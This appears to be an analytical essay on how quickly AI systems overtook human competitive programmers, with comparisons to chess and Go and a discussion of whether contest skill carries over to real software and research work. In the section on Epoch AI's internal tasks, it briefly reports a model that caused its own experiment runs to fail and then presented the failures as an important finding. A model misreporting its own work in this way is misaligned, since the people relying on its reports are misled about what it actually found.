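Published ratings have hardly risen since then. DeepSeek's 3471, from September 2026, is only 16 points above the figure Google published seven months earlier. But OpenAI's system beat the AtCoder finalists during those months, so published ratings have probably levelled off because they no longer cover the strongest systems.

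### Where does the range start and end?

The time AI took to cross the human range depends on which results count as the start and the finish.

| Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode near the median entrant, December 2021 | o3 above 99.8% of Codeforces competitors, December 2024 | 3 years |
| AlphaCode, December 2021 | OpenAI ahead of every team at the ICPC finals, September 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
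| AlphaCode, December 2021 | GrandCode first in a combined Codeforces round, March 2026 | 4 years 3 months |
| AlphaCode, December 2021 | OpenAI ahead of every finalist in both AtCoder divisions, July 2026 | 4 years 7 months |
| GPT-4o above 11% of Codeforces competitors, May 2024 | o3, December 2024 | 7 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI at AtCoder, July 2026 | 2 years 2 months |

The AtCoder finals are the best end point for the crossing, because they bring together top programmers of any age and include both exact and optimisation problems. The ICPC finals are only for university teams, and OpenAI led there by a single problem, while GrandCode's rounds were unsupervised.

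The date is slightly later for the IOI. Ficek and colleagues believe their August 2026 run was the first in which an AI system outscored the best human on an IOI problem set. This is a lower standard than AtCoder's, however, because IOI contestants are secondary-school students.

OpenAI's own account also dates the end of the crossing to 2026. Borys Minaiev, quoted in The Decoder, said the system usually solved every problem in under an hour in tests on earlier AtCoder contests. Six months before the final, however, it could not have solved most of the 2026 problems. A system that solved two of the five would probably have finished behind the best human, who solved three.

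The start of the crossing is less open to dispute. AlphaCode ranked near the middle of the entrants in its ten contests but ahead of 72% of recent users, so AI had already passed the median user. That can't have happened much earlier, because in mid-2021 Codex solved only 3.2% of competition-level problems with 1,000 attempts at each.

General-purpose models crossed the same range in about half the time. In May 2024, GPT-4o was rated 808, well below the median Codeforces user's rating of 1073 that November. By September, o1 had reached 1673. General-purpose models therefore passed the median in mid-2024, about two years before the AtCoder final. AlphaCode had reached the median so much earlier only because it could generate up to a million programs for each problem.

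Using results from a single yearly contest avoids comparing different fields of contestants. The IOI's problems change every year, but the gold threshold and the best human score give some idea of how hard they were.

| IOI | AI score | Share of the gold threshold | Share of the best human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (OpenAI) | 213 | 59% | – |
| 2025 (OpenAI) | 533.29 | 122% | 90% |
| 2026 (NVIDIA) | 535.4 | 148% | 107% |

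OpenAI's entry placed in the 49th percentile of olympiad contestants in 2024 and, according to The Decoder, in the 98th a year later. AI went from the middle of this field to above the top in two years. The range of ability is narrower than on Codeforces because the students at the olympiad are already among the best programmers of their age.

### Why do percentiles put the finish in 2024?

In December 2024, o3 was ahead of 99.8% of Codeforces competitors, but its rating was only 56% of the way from the median user's to the best user's, which was 4009.

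The two measures differ because most users are near the bottom of the scale, where gaining the same number of points moves a system past far more of them than it would near the top.

| Step | Rating points | Percentile points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 865 | 78 |
| o1 to o3 | 1,051 | 10.8 |
| o3 to the best human | 1,285 | 0.2 |

The last step was the longest in rating points but barely changed the percentile. It still mattered a great deal in practice, because under the rating formula o3 would have finished ahead of someone rated 4009 only about once in 1,600 contests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* acknowledged that the very best humans "still solve more problems than AI, for now".

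A system's rank shows how far it is from the top better than its percentile does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said o3 ranked 175th in the world, and Google's figures place Deep Think eighth. The number of people ahead of the best rated model fell from 174 to 7 in 14 months, halving about every three months. The percentile rose from 99.8 to about 99.99.

Percentiles are still the right measure for some purposes, such as telling a teacher whether a model can do the work of nearly all her students. From the end of 2024, however, they no longer helped show when AI passed the best programmers.

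### A new method, or more compute?

Progress was fastest as companies moved from sampling huge numbers of programs to training reasoning models. They were also spending more on computation, so the timing alone doesn't show which change caused the speedup.

More computation with AlphaCode's method would not have been enough. Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode models of different sizes, each with a million samples per problem and without clustering. A model with about one billion parameters solved 24.2% of the validation problems, and one with 41 billion solved 31.8%. Making the model about 36 times larger added less than eight percentage points, although DeepMind had stopped training the largest model early.

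The share of problems AlphaCode solved rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points with each tenfold increase in samples. At that rate, it would have needed roughly 400 trillion samples per problem to match the 72% that o3 solved, and o3's test problems came from harder contests. Li and colleagues found that larger models gained only slightly more from each increase in samples. Without clustering, a tenfold increase added 4.4 points for their 9-billion-parameter model and 5.0 points for their largest.

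DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning mattered. DeepSeek applied it to a model it had already pre-trained, so R1-Zero's large improvement could not have come from a larger or better base model.

Altman gave OpenAI's view of the method's value in a talk at the University of Tokyo in early 2025, and the forum post *We're doing this new project called Stargate which has about 100 times* quotes the main remarks. Altman said that each new GPT number had meant roughly a hundredfold increase in scale, but that much smaller reasoning models were now getting scores on many benchmarks that OpenAI would have expected only from "GPT-6, something like that". That would make the method's gain on those benchmarks equivalent to a 10,000-fold increase in scale over GPT-4. This is a loose estimate from someone with an interest in the answer, and it is not specific to programming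 contests.

Once the method existed, more computation probably accounted for much of the further gain. OpenAI attributes the rise from o1-preview's 1258 to o1's 1673 to further training, and it trained o3 with much more computation than o1. But it did not publish the amounts, so outsiders cannot calculate how many rating points each tenfold increase in computation added. Better base models may also have contributed. A commenter on the forum post thought they did more to make the new reinforcement learning work than any change in the technique.

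In chess, researchers can separate the effects of faster hardware and better algorithms because old programs still run. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes matches between an old version of the program Stockfish and a newer one, with varying amounts of computing time for each. If the old version catches up when it has more time, faster hardware could have produced the same improvement. Computation explained 30–50% of the rating gain over about a decade, and better algorithms explained the rest.

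A similar experiment on contest programming would apply o3's training to an older base model, and train o1 further with its original method until it had used as much computation as o3. The companies could do this, but it would be expensive, and none has published such a comparison. The available data therefore show that the new method was necessary for progress at this speed and cost, but not how much of the 91 points a month came from it.

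### How long did chess and Go take?

The research project AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in several fields. Its definitions differ from the ones used so far, mainly because it starts the range at beginner level.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start to 1957, when a program played at an Elo rating of around 800, the level of a human beginner, and the finish to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and the best human, Garry Kasparov, 2851. The crossing took about 49 years by these dates, though the 1957 rating comes from an unsourced chart.

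*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human player. Programs were better than beginners by 1987, and DeepMind's AlphaGo passed the best player in 2017. That May, AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, but three games are too few to prove that it was stronger. Grace therefore relied on a later version, which beat the May version in 89 of 100 games.

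Suppose the May version had only an 11% chance of beating Ke Jie in a game, or odds of 11 to 89. The later version had odds of 89 to 11 of beating the May version. Multiplying the two gives the later version even odds of beating Ke Jie. If the May version was better than that, as its win suggests, the later version was stronger than the best human.

Starting from beginners makes these crossings look longer than the one in programming. A fairer comparison with AlphaCode would start near the average player, whom AI Impacts places at about 1500 in chess. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the chess computer Novag Super Constellation had a rating of 1631 in 1984, and the program Shredder 9 passed human levels in 2005.

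| Field | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Highest machine rating passes highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Chess | Slightly above the average player, 1984 | Past human levels, 2005 | About 21 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Stronger than the best player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Programming contests | Near the median entrant, 2021 | Ahead of every AtCoder finalist, 2026 | 4 years 7 months |

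Even with the closer definition, the crossing in chess took more than four times as long, and the range was probably shorter. About 1,400 points separate the average chess player from the highest human rating on record, while about 2,900 separate the median Codeforces user from the best. The comparison is rough because the two scales cover different groups of people.

The difference is partly because AI entered programming contests late. The 1957 program was apparently the first that could play a complete game of chess, and it was already as good as a beginner, so AI Impacts starts counting when computers were extremely slow. A contest problem is a page of ordinary language, and AI could do almost nothing with it until there were large language models. By then, companies had far more hardware and training data than chess programmers had in 1957.

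Image classification also crossed a range of human performance quickly. AI Impacts (2020) found that it took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. This range is much narrower, since it doesn't extend to the best person in the world.

AI Impacts also has a stricter standard for when AI has finished crossing the human range. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts doesn't count this as the crossing, because winning a match doesn't prove that Deep Blue had the higher rating. It dates the crossing to Rybka, nine years later. By the same standard, no AI system with a published Codeforces rating had crossed the human range by September 2026, since DeepSeek's 3471 was still 321 points below the leader, Benq. The AtCoder final is more like Deep Blue's match, but OpenAI's system scored nearly twice as many points there as the best finalist,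 so luck is an unlikely explanation.

In chess, progress did not slow down when programs reached the level of the best humans. By July 2020, the best program was rated 3558, which was 656 points above Rybka's 2006 rating. That is a gain of 47 points a year, compared with 43 a year between 1957 and 2006. Programming contests could hide a similar trend, because a system that has solved every problem can improve only by solving them faster.

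### What did people expect?

In December 2023, after reconstructing AlphaCode 2's results, Chilli did not think AI would solve competitive programming imminently. Chilli argued that the easier problems need little new insight and that the best contestants are very far above the typical one. A year later, o3 reached a rating of 2724, which was probably faster progress than this view implied. But the best humans stayed ahead for another 19 months, largely because of the gap between top and typical contestants that Chilli had pointed out.

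Forecasters were also cautious about 2024. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 489 forecasters answered *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024) and put the chance at about 1%. They were right, and GrandCode's wins came in March 2026, almost 15 months after the deadline.

Forecasters expected AI to reach gold at the olympiad slightly later than it did. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) had a median forecast of 28 November 2025, but resolved on 3 February 2025. That month, OpenAI published o3's gold-level score from a simulated contest on the 2024 problems. Even if only a live result counts, OpenAI's score at the 2025 olympiad came about four months before the forecast date. Forecasters could update their answers until the question resolved, so the median does not show what they thought in 2022.

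The forecast for a harder question may still prove accurate. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) covers coding problems solved on the first try, and its median forecast in 2025 was 2027. In Ficek and colleagues' test, GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of *LiveCodeBench Pro* with a single program per problem. This suggests that models reached roughly this level in 2026, though the exact date depends on which problems count.

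After o3, many people expected AI to cross the rest of the human range within months. In the Tokyo talk, Altman said that OpenAI's best internal model already ranked around 50th and that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". The Rundown AI reported the same prediction.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had won the ICPC finals but had lost to Dębiak in AtCoder's heuristic division and to five students at the IOI. It clearly beat the best individual programmers in July 2026, about seven months after Altman's date. OpenAI may have had a top-ranked model on its internal Codeforces test by December 2025, but Minaiev's remark makes it doubtful that this model would have beaten the best humans on AtCoder's hardest problems.

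Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were similarly optimistic. In *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*, they bet on whether an AI would pass 3985, then the highest human rating, by the end of 2025. The market probability was 69% on 9 January 2025 and 42% by the end of the month, but so few people had traded that one person could have caused most of the change.

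Traders in a larger Manifold market, *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*, bet on the best AI rating at the end of 2025. In April, they gave a 66% chance to a rating of 4000 or more and only 7% to one between 3250 and 3500. Deep Think's rating of 3455, which Google published six weeks after the deadline, falls in the lower range. Traders were more cautious about live contests. Four days before the 2025 AtCoder final, in which OpenAI's system came second, Manifold traders gave AI a 25% chance of beating the humans.

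The rates of progress make the optimism of early 2025 easy to understand. Starting from o3's rating, AI had to gain about 105 points a month to pass 3985 within a year.

| Rate assumed after December 2024 | Points per month | AI passes 3985 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 274 | May 2025 |
| AlphaCode 2 to o3 | 91 | February 2026 |
| o3 to Deep Think | 52 | December 2026 |

At 274 points a month, the rate for OpenAI's general-purpose models alone, AI would have passed the best human by the spring. That rate was based on just seven months, in which OpenAI introduced a new training method and then greatly increased the computation behind it. Extrapolating from the longer record, which included AlphaCode 2, gave a date only five months before the AtCoder final.

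## Does skill in contests carry over to other work?

Programming contests have several features that make them unusually easy to train AI on, and most jobs lack at least some of these features. AI may therefore not go from average to best as quickly in other skilled computer work as it did in contests.

### Why contests are easy to train on

A contest problem states exactly what the program must do. The statement of "Backspace" even specifies the size of the largest input. Ordinary software work often starts with a vaguer request. If a company wants an undo button in an editor that several people use at once, somebody has to decide, based on what the users want, whether the button should also undo a colleague's changes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how developers post a task in a shared list and agree on what it requires before one of them writes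 the code.

A machine marks every contest answer, which matters because reinforcement learning needs so many marked answers. Even NVIDIA's short training run for Nano-CC used about 40,000 programs. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would have taken a person over 6,600 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Developers write automatic tests for ordinary software too, but after a change passes them, other developers read it and may ask for modifications before it joins the main version. They look for some qualities that are hard to test automatically, such as whether the code will be easy to change later.

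Contest sites also keep decades of old problems with tests and correct solutions, and NVIDIA's team collected 22,000 of these problems. GitHub holds far more code, but much of it lacks a full explanation of what each change was for or tests that would catch a wrong version.

Finally, most contests last only a few hours, so a model can attempt a problem and get a verdict quickly. But a bad decision about how to store a company's data may cause no trouble for two years. DeepSeek's training method compares 16 attempts at the same task, which isn't possible when judging each attempt requires two years of a company's operations.

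### Did better contest models also get better at software?

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI tested its models on two sets of software tasks. HackerRank Astra has 65 small projects in which a model builds features that involve several files. It provides no public tests, so a system can't use such tests to filter its programs the way o1-ioi did on Codeforces. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must fix the problem by changing the code.

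The table compares gains on these tests with gains in Codeforces rating. The Astra figures are for a single attempt at each task.

| Step | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | HackerRank Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | +8.1 points | +9.98 points |
| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | +8.6 points | +3.03 points |
| o1 to o3 | +1,051 | +22.8 points | – |

SWE-bench scores rose almost in proportion to Codeforces ratings, by 1.8 to 2.2 points for every 100 rating points. Astra scores followed Codeforces ratings less closely. From o1-preview to o1, the Codeforces rating rose nearly as much as in the previous step, but the Astra score rose by only about two tasks out of 65, to 63.92%.

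OpenAI used no special selection procedure for SWE-bench, so the gains there came from the models themselves. But those gains don't show that practice on contest problems made the models better at software engineering. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 on many kinds of task, which could have improved each skill separately. A score for o1-ioi, which had extra training on programming, would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports none on either software test.

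GLM-5.2 did well on contest problems after training that focused on long programming tasks. This is only weak evidence that skill at such tasks carries over to contests, because the training probably included contest problems too.

### SWE-bench since then

SWE-bench Verified has many of the features that make contests easy to train on. According to the research group Epoch AI, it checks fixes with automatic tests, and most of its tasks would take an engineer less than an hour. The group also rates the risk of contamination as high and warns that results may not apply to companies' private code. A gain on the benchmark is therefore evidence that skill transfers to realistic code, but not that it transfers to work without clear instructions or automatic marking.

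OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI later examined SWE-bench Pro as well and reported that the best models had gone from solving 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months.

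The rating formula allows a rough comparison with progress in contests. The odds of solving a SWE-bench Pro task rose from about 0.30 to 4.08, a factor of 13. If all the tasks were equally hard, that would equal a gain of about 450 rating points, or 56 a month. Published Codeforces ratings rose by 52 points a month between o3 and Deep Think. The real gain on SWE-bench Pro may have been larger, because the average score rises more slowly when some tasks are easy and others hard. It may also have been smaller, if some solutions were in the training data. Even so, progress on software tasks with automatic tests seems to have been about as fast as progress in contests.

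### How contest problems compare with other tasks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares a wider range of tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures each model's "50% time horizon", the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long a task takes people, however quickly the model works. METR assumes that success depends on task length like this:

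P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time people need for the task, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's average β on its own software tasks is about 0.6. With that value, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time |
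|---|---|---|
| Contest programming, mathematics contests, science questions and software tasks | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | – | About 20 months |

Contest problems were therefore fairly typical of the intellectual tasks in the comparison, in both horizon and rate of progress. Models were much worse at operating a computer, where they were about two years behind but improving at a similar rate. Part of that delay may have had little to do with reasoning, because inaccurate mouse clicks occurred in more than 75% of the failures examined in one of the two computer-use benchmarks.

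The estimate for contest problems is rough. METR used LiveCodeBench, whose problems come mostly from LeetCode and AtCoder and are much easier than those on Codeforces. One author estimated the task times from memories of practising for job interviews, at about 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. Models' success also fell more steeply on harder contest problems than on longer software tasks. For the two slopes to match, a hard problem would have to take about 40 times as long as an easy one. Hard contest problems are evidently more difficult for models than the estimated times suggest.

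A more serious limitation is that nearly all of these tasks come from benchmarks. METR notes that benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, so companies can easily use reinforcement learning to improve their models' performance on them. People may also build benchmarks for skills that AI is about to acquire. The comparison is good evidence that contests resemble other automatically marked tasks, but much weaker evidence about work that isn't marked automatically.

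METR doesn't know whether AI performance on real work is a fixed time behind benchmark performance or is improving more slowly. If the horizon for some job is 50 times shorter than the one for contest problems and both double every four months, the job's horizon will stay just under two years behind. If the job's horizon instead doubles only every 20 months, it will grow eightfold in five years while the contest horizon grows more than 30,000-fold.

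Even a long time horizon on software tasks doesn't mean a model can do a programmer's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in eight hours. Someone who has worked on the project for years knows many things a benchmark task has to leave out or write down.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

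Epoch AI has tried to measure this kind of work by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, so the models were not necessarily 65% of the way to doing the jobs. A human employee who submitted the same work would have had to revise it.

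The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. For example, when GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Hidden tests would probably have exposed such a mistake in a contest, but here somebody had to read the report and notice that the result made no sense.

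Newer models did no better against the full standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models reached an employee's level on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for any system that relies on a model to choose its best answer, although in a contest the judge's verdict can correct a bad choice.

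Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The benchmarks therefore didn't reflect a large difference in how useful the models were for these jobs. But the best score rose by 17 points from one Claude model to the next, so if the tasks and marking were comparable in both rounds, performance on hand-marked work may be improving quickly too. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

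Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample. On a benchmark of paid work, the best AI agent scored even lower, at 4.17% in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026). Agents could often do parts of a project but rarely all of it reliably. The top-scoring agent used Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than any Claude model named in Epoch AI's results.

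OpenAI has the best record in live contests, but its models don't always lead in software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a record score of 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields but calls it bad at software engineering. OpenAI's winning AtCoder entry was an earlier model, so these results don't compare contest and software engineering skill in the same system, but they do make it risky to infer one from the other.

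### More code, but few more releases

An AI system can write code well without much effect on how much software people release. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, to agents that work on a task alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all of these tools.

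| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means more of one is a poor replacement for the other.

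A simplified version of their model has one stage of coding and one of review, with equal weight:

output = ((code⁻³ + review⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If code, review and output all start at 1, multiplying code by 2.8 while review stays the same raises output by only 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by 26%. The full model has several stages, but there too, reviewers determine how much the team can release once there is plenty of code.

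More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them.

These results are about the combined output of people and AI, so they don't show that AI can't review code or manage a release. If companies let agents do more of that work, the bottleneck could move or disappear. The GitHub data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and the study could judge quality only indirectly. Demirer and colleagues cite conflicting research on the same question. AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive in a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, while other studies found gains of 35–40%.

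In a contest, the work ends when the judge accepts the program. None of these later stages follow, so a faster programmer gets the full benefit of the extra speed.

### An early sign or a special case?

General-purpose models now do very well in programming contests, which is the best reason to see contests as an early sign of progress elsewhere. Success in one game used to be weak evidence of success in another, because researchers first beat the best people at chess, Go and poker with a different system for each. But OpenAI's strongest model at the 2025 informatics olympiad was one the company had already used for the mathematical olympiad. On this view, contests came first because they were easy to train on, and the same models will improve at other work as companies give them better tools and more varied training. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost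 as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, though still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

The opposing view is that training has become general only across tasks that can be scored automatically. SWE-bench and most of METR's tasks are scored this way too, so fast progress on them is to be expected if this view is right. The models Epoch AI tested did worst on tasks with open-ended instructions and no simple test for a good answer. If that is the main obstacle, a company could keep improving its contest results for years without overcoming it.

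The evidence so far supports the first view for well-defined software tasks, on which models have improved at about the same pace as on contest problems. For open-ended work, there are too few repeated measurements to tell. It would be evidence for the first view if scores on hand-marked tasks kept rising with each new model, especially on tasks for which companies had built no automatic tests. It would be evidence for the second if those scores levelled off while benchmark scores kept rising, or rose only after companies had found a way to mark that kind of work automatically.

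Data on software releases could also help, but only where agents review code as well as write it. If releases there rise as fast as commits, human review was probably the bottleneck. If releases rise more slowly than commits and users report more faults, the models' skill at writing code has not carried over to judging it.

The evidence lacks a comparison between two models that differ only in whether they were trained on contest problems. Such a comparison would test the question more directly if people also graded both models' work on open-ended tasks without knowing which model produced it. The models o1 and o1-ioi are close to such a pair, but results from models that old might not hold for current ones.
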